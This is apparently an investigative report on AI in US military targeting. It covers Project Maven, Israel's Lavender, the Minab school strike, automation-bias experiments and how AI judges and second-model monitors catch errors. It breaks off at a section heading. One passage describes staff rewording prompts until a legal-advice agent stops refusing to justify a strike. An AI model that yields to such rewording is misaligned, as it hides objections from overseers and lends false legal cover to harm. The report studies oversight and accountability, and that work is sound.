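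Language models can look for faults that simple rules can't describe, such as a summary that overstates its evidence. Two measures show how well they do this. Precision is the share of flagged entries that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty entries that get flagged. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, but low recall is more dangerous after a strike because nobody looks at the entries the software misses.

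Recall is also harder to measure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used an AI tool to flag failures in the logs of AI agents and checked some of the flags by hand. In samples of 31 to 49 runs, between 87 and 100 percent of the checked flags were correct. The paper reported only precision, because finding the failures the tool had missed would have meant searching long and complex transcripts.

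*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges of customer transactions, cites earlier studies in which AI judges missed many errors. In 2024 research, GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer errors than people did. In a 2025 study, AI judges correctly rejected less than a quarter of bad answers. Those studies tested older models on single answers, so current models may do considerably better.

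A more recent test still found substantial disagreement about individual cases. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Terra and human judges decide whether AI agents had recovered from an error partway through a computer task. Both passed 29 of the 245 attempts, but only 22 of those were the same attempts. They agreed on 94 percent of all attempts, but a judge that failed every attempt would have agreed with the humans on 88 percent.

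Serious errors in a military log are probably much rarer than successes were in that test, which makes sorting harder. Suppose 40,000 of the 40 million exchanges are faulty, and the software catches 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound ones. It would correctly flag 32,000 exchanges and wrongly flag about 400,000. Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each would take about 4,500 people a day, and the software would still miss 8,000 faulty exchanges. The military would therefore probably use it mainly to set priorities within the upper tiers.

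Flags can also help to estimate how many faults there are. *Catching One in Five* points to a formula from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, that corrects for a checker's known mistakes:

true fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the software flags 1.079 percent of all exchanges. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 1 percent leaves 0.079, and dividing by 0.79 gives the correct fault rate of 0.1 percent. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.9 percent, the same flag rate would imply about 90,000 faulty exchanges instead of 40,000.

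*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that an AI judge's error rates, including its false-alarm rate, can depend on the material it reads, so rates measured on one agent cannot generally be applied to another. It recommends having people audit a random sample with known selection probabilities, and correcting the judge's results only for agents the calibration covers. For Maven, that would mean measuring the error rates again after each change of model.

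The logs themselves can limit what software finds. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence, and that records in the same format may not mean the same thing. For example, "approved" might mean in one system that an officer accepted an answer, and in another that it passed an automatic check. Software that treated the two alike could skip answers that no person had looked at.

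## Can lawyers and commanders still review each strike?

US commanders say people make the final decision on every strike in Iran, but witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it is enough depends on how much time reviewers have and how they use it.

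### Strike tempo and review time

Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Stanley's court statement mentions 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. On the first day, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, the average gap was under 90 seconds. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, discussed that day in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held about three months into the war. He estimated that officers would have had about 70 seconds per decision if they had taken the targets one after another.

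The time between strikes is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on a particular target. Targeting teams work on many targets in parallel, just as a car factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build. Teams can also prepare fixed targets months or years before a war.

The total workload is a better guide. The table shows how many people working 12-hour shifts a command would need for three assumed review times.

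| Time spent on each target | People needed at 342 targets a day | People needed at 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 29 | 83 |
| 4 hours | 114 | 333 |

A headquarters could probably find the seven lawyers needed to review each target summary for 15 minutes. Re-examining the intelligence behind each summary might take hours, and the headquarters would then need over a hundred people with the right clearances.

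Much of this work can happen before a war, but an early review can go out of date. If analysts checked a site in 2024 and the command strikes it in 2026, someone has to check it again, probably during the busiest days of the campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on Project Maven in its early days, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he believed a person had checked every target on the first day. But he assumed a site already on the standing list would have been approved very quickly.

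Targets that appear at short notice leave much less time for review. Shanahan said that for these, the process that ends with a senior commander's decision can take "single-digit minutes." He also said that in every US conflict, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks of working through the prepared list. The share of short-notice targets may therefore have risen during the campaign, and that share would be a better guide to review time than the total of 13,000.

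A command can add analysts more easily than it can add commanders. A commander who individually approved 342 targets in a 12-hour day would have about two minutes for each. In practice, commanders delegate and approve whole lists, so they depend heavily on what their staff tell them.

Official claims about speed don't show how long review takes. In the May statement to Congress, Stanley wrote that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds." Stanley also wrote that synchronizing targeting in Central Command's region takes hours instead of weeks. The two figures presumably describe different tasks. Software can match a target with an aircraft in seconds, but that speed doesn't indicate how much time a lawyer spent reviewing the target.

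The statement gives numbers for targets, users and AI agents, but not for the lawyers or analysts who reviewed the targets. Shanahan thought Central Command probably had too few targeting experts and said the US military doesn't have enough of them anywhere. The Intercept (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper, the command's chief, said its civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. The Trump administration has also sidelined judge advocates, according to *ICYMI* (2026) from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

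To judge whether lawyers could review each strike, an outsider would need to know how many judge advocates were on shift at the headquarters that approved the strikes, and whether they could open the target folders. The total number of judge advocates in the armed forces would not help much, because many work on courts-martial, contracts and personnel cases.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of shallow approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to Longreads's summary (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the system had chosen someone. One source said human staff often served only as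 a "rubber stamp" and that they personally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 30,000 names in 14 twelve-hour shifts. But what the officer checked matters more than how long it took. Feldstein cited reports of an error rate of about 10 percent for Israel's AI targeting systems. However long the officer spends, confirming that a target is male only catches errors where the software has selected a woman, not those where it has wrongly linked a man to Hamas.

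The Israeli military (IDF) denied the account. It told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, and that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said the database was not a list of people eligible for attack and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

In a longer account (2024, updated this October), the IDF adds that an authorized intelligence officer must approve the analyst's identification and that an operational commander then decides whether to strike. It also describes a second tool, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine. Under the IDF's rules, neither tool can be the only basis for choosing a target.

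The IDF describes what its procedures require, while the sources in +972 describe what officers did. The two accounts could both be true, because officers can skip independent checks that the rules require. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the accounts on the legal blog Opinio Juris, finds them at least partly compatible and asks what happened after the software's initial assessment.

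Other reporting supports parts of each account. According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post reported that an intelligence analyst vetted the software's recommendations before a senior officer added them to the target bank. But an Israeli intelligence source quoted in The Conversation said that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all."

The 20-second claim is weak evidence about the whole army. It comes from one unnamed person describing their own habit, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the accounts. Citing the Post's investigation, the security researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the IDF's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

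If so, training individual officers to be more skeptical would not solve the problem, because an officer who follows an order to accept a list with a known error rate is not showing automation bias. Investigators would need both the order and the log of what each officer opened to find out which explanation is right.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested how readily people accept advice from AI in a simple military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy.

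After five practice rounds, participants completed ten more with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust AI but too little to recognize its limits. Some of the advice was correct, so the figures show how much people relied on AI but not how often it misled them.

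In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, while the civilians did so 9.0 percent of the time.

These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For the rounds it got wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. About one in 12 wrong recommendations therefore changed a cadet's mind, even though the cadet could see the features needed to reject it.

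The paper reports that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, but that figure is probably too high. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and, judging by the number of rounds, they seem to have included participants who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

Rejecting good advice from a system can still be deadly. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew overrode the ship's combat system, which, according to the paper, had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

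The cadets switched more often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6 percent). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that military reviewers can use information about reliability if they get it. A target folder could, for example, show how often a detector mistook trucks for launchers in tests.

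The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier. A more important limitation is that participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In Maven, the software marks an object before the analyst has judged it, which could make independent judgment harder.

The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software's output leaves it out, as with the clinic missing from the summary of Building 12. A cadet could compare an aircraft's tail with a guide, but a lawyer reading a summary can't see a report it omits. Neither experiment used a language model, so the results don't show whether a fluent paragraph with four references would be easier or harder to doubt than a one-word label.

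Better software may make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Even so, better software can reduce the number of errors that get past review. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors, they miss errors in 2 percent of its answers. If a better model is wrong 1 percent of the time and reviewers catch only 30 percent of its errors, they miss errors in 0.7 percent of its answers.

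### The human-machine team

Stanley defends the Pentagon's approach by arguing that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. At a conference in May, Stanley said that each makes mistakes when working alone and that the goal was "the best human-machine team possible," Breaking Defense reported. Machines would process the data quickly, and people would contribute context and legal judgment.

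AI could plausibly help catch some errors. Software can compare far more sources than an analyst can, and it doesn't get tired after 16 hours of drone video. Shanahan suggested that AI could flag a target if Google Maps showed a school at the site. But a person and a machine can check each other only if they have some independent basis for judgment. If both rely on the same wrong database entry, they will probably make the same mistake.

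The related argument that faster analysis leaves more time for judgment holds only if the number of targets doesn't rise too much. Suppose a targeting team has 400 working hours a day, and each target takes three hours to research and one hour to judge. The team can handle 100 targets a day. If AI cuts the research to half an hour, the team can spend three and a half hours judging each of the 100. But if the commander asks for 400 targets, the team has half an hour to judge each one.

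Shanahan used to argue that AI would give targeting staff more time for review. He told the panel he was no longer sure, because the pressure to do more had become so intense. He also questioned the value of boasting about 1,000 targets a day when ten well-chosen ones might matter more. Two people familiar with the operation in Gaza told the Washington Post (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that Israel had used Habsora to refill its target bank quickly and keep the campaign going.

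Some officers think that a large war would leave no time for elaborate review. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency would be useful against an opponent such as China. That may be true of missile launchers that move every few minutes, but it is less convincing for fixed sites at the start of a campaign, when the attacker largely chooses the date and the number of targets.

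Craig Jones, who wrote a book on military lawyers, takes the opposite view from Stanley. He argues in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) that AI multiplies the degree of error by orders of magnitude, but he gives no data. At the same error rate, ten times as many strikes would produce ten times as many errors, so more civilians could die even if Stanley is right about the rate.

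There is little public evidence from operations. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, finds no sign that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction there in December 2017. But the number of US strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still classified, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the campaign.

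Shabibi also describes a 2019 case from the US raid in Syria on the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severely injured a third, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

The software found the vehicle quickly, which is the kind of task Stanley says machines are good at. But finding a vehicle does not establish who is inside it, and that part of the decision needed human judgment. Counting the detection as a success for the team would overlook the need for that judgment.

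### Data that would test the claim

The most useful figures would be how often reviewers reject the software's suggestions and how long each review takes. Neither is easy to interpret alone. A rejection rate of 1 percent could mean that the suggestions were excellent or that nobody was checking them.

The rejection rate is more informative when someone has measured the software's error rate separately. If 10 percent of suggested targets are wrong and reviewers reject only 2 percent of all suggestions, then at least 8 percent of all suggestions are errors that reviewers approved, even if every rejection was correct. Equal rates wouldn't prove that review is working, because reviewers who reject 10 percent of suggestions may be rejecting the wrong ones.

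Time per decision can also be misleading, because a folder can stay open while the officer is away. It would help to compare two groups of targets, those whose sources agree and those with a contradictory report in the file. Reviewers who read the sources should usually take longer over the second group and reject more of them. If the times and rejection rates were the same for both groups, the reviewers probably weren't reading the sources.

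A proper test would give the same past targets to analysts alone, to the software alone and to analysts using the software, then compare all three sets of results with what was at each site. Shanahan told the panel that any after-action analysis must include this kind of comparison. Feldstein said he did not know the error rate in Iran, and that the information was either classified or did not exist.

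The people who check what was at each site also need some independence. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the same panel that it is best practice for one unit to carry out a strike and another to assess the result. Otherwise, the staff who accepted the software's description of a building might also decide whether that description was right.

### AI inside the legal review

AI may also advise the people who are supposed to check it. In the May statement, Stanley wrote that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, with uses including "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict." Stanley described the agents as replacements for static manuals. The platform had over 1.2 million users, and just over 30,000 people had received training, about one for every 40 users.

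The statement includes no accuracy figures for the legal agents and no information on whether anyone uses them for targeting. A soldier who asks how to treat a captured medic may get a quicker and clearer answer from an agent than from a manual of more than a thousand pages. If the answer cites a paragraph of the Law of War Manual, the soldier or a lawyer can look it up in a minute.

Advice on a strike is harder to check because it depends on facts as well as rules. Suppose a judge advocate gives an agent the summary of Building 12 and asks whether the military may attack the building. The agent could correctly explain that an active communications center is a military objective, list the necessary precautions and draft a well-reasoned opinion, but the opinion would be useless because the building contains a clinic. The lawyer might become more confident even though the agent never examined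 the evidence.

Proportionality is also hard to review because no formula converts military advantage into an acceptable number of civilian deaths. A model can organize the considerations and point out one that the lawyer forgot, but its conclusion is a judgment that nobody can verify by looking up a rule. The commander remains responsible for the decision.

Using a second AI system to check the first can help, but less than it might seem. The chance that both miss an error is:

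chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses what the first missed

If two systems each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors will get past both. If the second system misses half of the errors that the first missed, 5 percent will get past both. If the second misses every error that the first missed, adding it catches no additional errors.

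A second model from another company isn't independent of the first if both read the same documents. For Building 12, a checker that received only the summary could not find the clinic. The checker would have to run its own search, with access to the civil affairs reports, and compare the results with the summary. A weaker model with those reports could be a better check than a stronger model without them.

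The safest use is probably to let AI raise doubts about a target but not clear it. Software could flag for a lawyer that a description is seven years old or that four references all derive from one source. If it flagged a fifth of 342 targets and each flag took an hour to resolve, a command would need about six more people on 12-hour shifts. Targets without a flag would still go through normal review.

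A command would need to know how often a legal agent gives bad advice before relying on it. Gary Corn, an adjunct law professor at American University, says in a KTVZ article that commanders need confidence that a system will stay "within the bounds of what the law allows in targeting." He was talking about autonomous systems, but the point also applies to advice. The Pentagon could give its agents and lawyers the same set of past target files with known legal or factual problems and compare how many each group finds.

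Even an accurate agent can give one-sided advice if someone asks it a one-sided question. If told to "draft the legal justification for this strike," it will tend to produce one, even though it would probably raise objections if told to "list the reasons this strike might be unlawful." A judge advocate asked for a justification can answer that there is none, and can take the matter to a more senior lawyer if the commander insists. An agent may also refuse, but a staff officer can reword the prompt until it complies. The target folder would then contain only the final opinion, and an investigator would need the log to find the earlier refusals.

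## What can investigators reconstruct when a strike goes wrong?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile strike killed more than 150 people at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials, satellite images and reporters' reconstructions. These sources make it fairly clear how US forces came to treat the school as a military site, but AI's role is much less clear.

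### The school and the death toll

The school shared a block with a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The strikes hit the school and at least six buildings in the compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website and had been online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

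President Trump said on March 7, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran," ProPublica reported. The next day, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The New York Times (2026) also verified the footage. Within days, the military's own preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, two officials said in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

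The death toll varies with the source. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* attributes another common figure, at least 175, to Iran's ambassador to the UN. The highest count, 182 people (168 children and 14 adults), comes from Iranian state media, as reported in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

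The counts differ in who died as well as how many. O'Connor's total includes 36 adults, while the Iranian total includes 14 adults and 48 more children than O'Connor's. The sources don't explain the difference, and an investigator would need names and ages to resolve it. The totals might also cover different parts of the block, which included a medical clinic. The Post could not establish whether anyone died at the clinic.

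### How an old label survived

US intelligence had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the systems involved did not exchange the information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder.

Another failure came much closer to the strike. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. They did so for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that repeated warnings to reverify the old intelligence appeared inside the Pentagon's own target-development platform.

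The difference between the missed note and the bypassed warnings matters legally. Just Security discusses how the law protects civilians when the intelligence behind a strike is wrong. Since the Rendulic case, courts have judged commanders on the information available at the time. A commander who never saw the 2019 note could argue that nothing pointed to a school. That argument is much weaker for someone who dismissed a warning that the entry was years old, because the obvious response was to look at a recent image.

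It's unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the label, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* suggests the label may have gone unchecked for so long because the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy.

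### What officials and Palantir say about AI

In March, officials told the Times that human error probably caused the strike, and Semafor's sources said the same. By then, investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. But in October, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a person had made the final decision.

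All of this could be true. If Maven used the old label, it could have recommended the site and a person could have approved it because of the same mistake. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays a similar argument, that outdated data and a very fast targeting process were to blame rather than a language model.

"Recommended" could also mean several things. Maven might have retrieved the site from a list that staff had built years earlier, moved it up a ranking, or proposed it as a new target after analyzing images. AI would have misidentified the school only in the last case. In the first two, it would have passed on a human error, possibly making the original entry seem more reliable than it was.

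Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be right if Maven accurately displayed a wrong entry. A fair assessment would also cover whether the screen made the entry's age obvious and how easily a user could continue past a warning.

The language model's role is even less clear. According to the Times, Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. CBS News could not verify whether the military used Claude in the Minab strike. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the replacement had no operational impact. The replacement could still make the strike harder to investigate if nobody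 kept a copy of the old model.

### An unpublished investigation

Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered a formal investigation in March. It is a "15-6," an administrative inquiry that usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action, according to Reuters (2026). The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, who lawmakers say submitted a first version of the report in April.

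Cooper said on May 19 that the investigation was "coming to an end," according to *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July, about two dozen Democratic senators publicly demanded the findings and asked for an unclassified account of what had gone wrong and what the department was doing to prevent another such strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

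In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the Minab school report until after the midterm elections on November 3 at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was not released before the elections.

Central Command also left out the last of the three standard phases of damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Staff completed the first two phases within a week and established that the United States had hit the school. Nobody had ordered the third by early July, which CNN's sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

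A US official told CNN that the investigation replaced the third phase because it had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA would have been reviewing target data it had helped to produce. But the investigating officer could have treated the DIA's review as one piece of evidence, and one of CNN's sources said the investigation and the review could have run at the same time.

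The same official blamed the delay since April on the complexity of the case, saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CNN's sources said instead that the Pentagon was "in damage control." Complexity could explain a long investigation, but not why the Pentagon couldn't publish even a short interim account. The Associated Press (2026) quotes an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

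Central Command also "locked down" the interviews with service members and let only a handful of officers read them. Restricting witness statements can be justified, for example to prevent witnesses from adjusting their accounts to match. But US forces were still striking Iran, and other targeting staff might have used the findings to look for similar errors.

### Which records would show whether AI mattered?

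Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Whether there can be one depends on which records survive. The table lists the most useful records and the public evidence for each.

| Record | What it could show | Public evidence that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry for the site, with earlier versions | What label staff saw on the day | Officials describe the old label but not its history |
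| The analyst's 2019 note | Who knew about the school, and where the information stopped | Press reports describe it |
| Warnings about old intelligence, and any log of who dismissed them | Who bypassed a warning, and when | Sources describe the warnings but no such log |
| Maven's recommendation and its inputs | Whether Maven proposed the site or took it from an old list | One news report of a recommendation, with no inputs |
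| Computer-vision labels | Whether a model misidentified the building | None |
| Language-model prompts, sources and answers | Whether a summary left out the school | None |
| Copies of the models in use | Whether investigators can test them again | None |
| Collateral damage estimate | Whether planners looked for civilians nearby | Doctrine requires one, but the Pentagon has not released it |
| Validation, legal advice and approval | Who approved the target, and on what advice | Doctrine requires a validation record but not a written legal opinion |
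| Interviews | What the staff believed | They exist, but few officers can read them |

"None" means only that nobody has publicly confirmed the record, so investigators may still have all of it. They may need to look in more than one place, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs a separate offshoot of Maven, according to Breaking Defense.

Even complete records would need interpretation. If the site had been on a target list since before 2019, planners might well have chosen it without any AI. Investigators could test this by checking whether it appeared on lists staff prepared before Maven's current version was in use. If it appeared only after a model had analyzed new images, AI was probably decisive.

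AI could also have contributed to the mistake by speeding up the strikes. If the command could have struck only 200 targets on the first day without Maven, and staff had spent the next week rechecking the others, someone might have caught the mistake. To assess this, investigators would need to know how many staff were verifying targets, how long each target waited for review, and how many other warnings commanders had bypassed, because the prompts and answers from February 28 wouldn't show it.

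### The Kunduz hospital strike, 2015

Two earlier US strikes show what investigators could recover when AI played little or no part in choosing the target. On October 3, 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead.

US Central Command's investigation, released in redacted form in April 2016, found that the crew had meant to attack a building the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the no-strike list, which included the hospital. They then left their planned position because they thought someone had fired a missile at them. From there, the target's coordinates led their sensors to an open field. The crew looked nearby for a large building that matched the description Afghan forces had passed to them through US troops on the ground, and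 chose the hospital.

Investigators could reconstruct this in detail because they had recordings of the crew's conversations, the coordinates and more than 65 interviews. The recordings were particularly useful because they captured how the crew convinced themselves that the wrong building was the target. When the aircraft returned to its original position, its sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the building that seemed to match the description.

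A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice the match. Software can do this kind of check in a fraction of a second, which supports Stanley's argument that machines can catch human errors.

The largest gap arose because the gunship's data link had stopped working. The aircraft could not send video or electronic messages, so nobody at headquarters could see what the crew saw. The Afghan request had also passed through several people by word of mouth, so investigators had to rely more on memory.

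Telephone calls were good evidence. MSF published a log of its calls and messages to US, Afghan and UN officials during the attack. According to Central Command, the first call to its headquarters came about 12 minutes after the firing began, and staff needed another 17 minutes to understand what was happening. The two sides still disagreed about how long the attack lasted, with the military's timeline showing about half an hour and MSF staff estimating an hour or more.

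### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US personnel had targeted Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization, because they mistook him for an Islamic State bomber.

The military had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Said interviewed 29 people and studied the video, which showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. He said the child was easy to miss in real time but visible to someone who knew to look.

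The drone's video recorded where the car went but could not show what was in it. Analysts thought the containers Ahmadi loaded were explosives. The New York Times obtained security camera footage from his office that suggested he was filling them with water. Some of the strongest evidence therefore came from a source the strike team did not have, and the Pentagon acknowledged its mistake only after the Times published its reconstruction.

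Records later released through a lawsuit also showed that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and had concluded within about three hours that it had killed at least three children. Despite these internal records, senior officials defended the strike in inaccurate public statements for more than two weeks.

| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
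| Most useful evidence | Crew recordings and coordinates | Drone video and interviews | Probably database history, warnings and interviews |
| Main gap | No video link to headquarters | No view of what the car carried | AI's role, and who bypassed the warnings |
| First official findings made public | After 53 days | After 19 days | Not after 271 days |

In Kunduz and Kabul, crews were watching the target when they made their final mistakes, and recorders were running. A Tomahawk has no crew, and the crucial mistakes behind the Minab strike were probably made at desks, some of them years earlier. An investigator therefore has to rely much more on records showing who edited, opened or dismissed what in a database.

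### What audits of civilian harm records found

Most strikes get far less attention than these. For an ordinary allegation, a command starts by checking whether its own log shows a strike at the reported place and time. If the log has the wrong coordinates or leaves out a partner's strike, staff can reject a true report without looking further.

At Congress's request, the research organization RAND independently reviewed the U.S. Department of Defense's civilian casualty policies. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022) found considerable weaknesses in how the department assessed and investigated civilian harm, and inconsistent practice between regions. It recommended a standard way to report civilian harm during operations.

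Just Security describes *In Search of Answers* (2020), a two-year study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School of more than 200 investigations that Central Command had released under the Freedom of Information Act. The study found that investigators had visited the site in only about one case in six and had interviewed military witnesses far more often than civilian ones.

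Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined a larger collection of more than 1,300 assessments from the air war against the Islamic State between 2014 and 2018. Most were quick reviews of whether an allegation was credible, not full investigations. The military accepted 216 of the allegations. Across all the assessments, its staff visited one site and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. In many reviews, the video was brief, obscured or missing.

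Site visits were often dangerous or impossible, particularly in territory held by the Islamic State, so the low numbers don't prove indifference. But phone calls to survivors and aid workers were often possible. Reviewers who relied only on the strike team's own video were likely to repeat the team's mistakes.

The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated targeting and civilian casualties in the same campaign in 2019, but much of that work is classified. A case from that year shows how evidence can depend on one person. After a strike near Baghuz, Syria, killed dozens of people, an Air Force lawyer ordered the crews to preserve their video and later took the case to the inspector general. Philipps and Schmitt (2021) report in *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians in Syria* that the inquiry stalled and that the inspector general's report left out the strike.

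In *Civilian Harm* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the Pentagon's reforms. Officials told the auditors they were unsure what would count as improvement and how the reforms should work in a large war. The Iran campaign has made the second question urgent, because a process that can investigate a few allegations a month may not keep up with 340 targets a day.

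### Instruction 3000.17 and its data system

The Pentagon's main response to these findings was an action plan in August 2022, followed in December 2023 by Instruction 3000.17 on civilian harm. The instruction gave commands a standing duty to mitigate and respond to civilian harm. They must consider reports from any source, including journalists and aid groups, and accept that harm occurred if the evidence makes it more likely than not.

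The action plan also called for a department-wide data platform so that every command would record operations and civilian harm in the same way. An analyst could then compare strikes across regions and look for repeated causes, such as outdated database entries. If each command kept its own spreadsheets and slides, it might see an error that recurs across commands as a one-off.

The instruction was still formally in force in June 2026, when the Pentagon's memo on casualty figures cited it as current. The department has since cut most of the staff who were meant to carry it out. There is no public sign that commands use the planned data platform, and it's unclear whether anyone is still building it.

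Even with a working platform, investigators probably could not have determined what part AI played in the Minab strike. The plan predates the use of language models in Maven and does not require commands to save prompts, answers or model versions. The platform would help most if each harm report included the target's unique number, so that an investigator could use it to find the target's folder and any AI log.

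### Does digital targeting leave better evidence?

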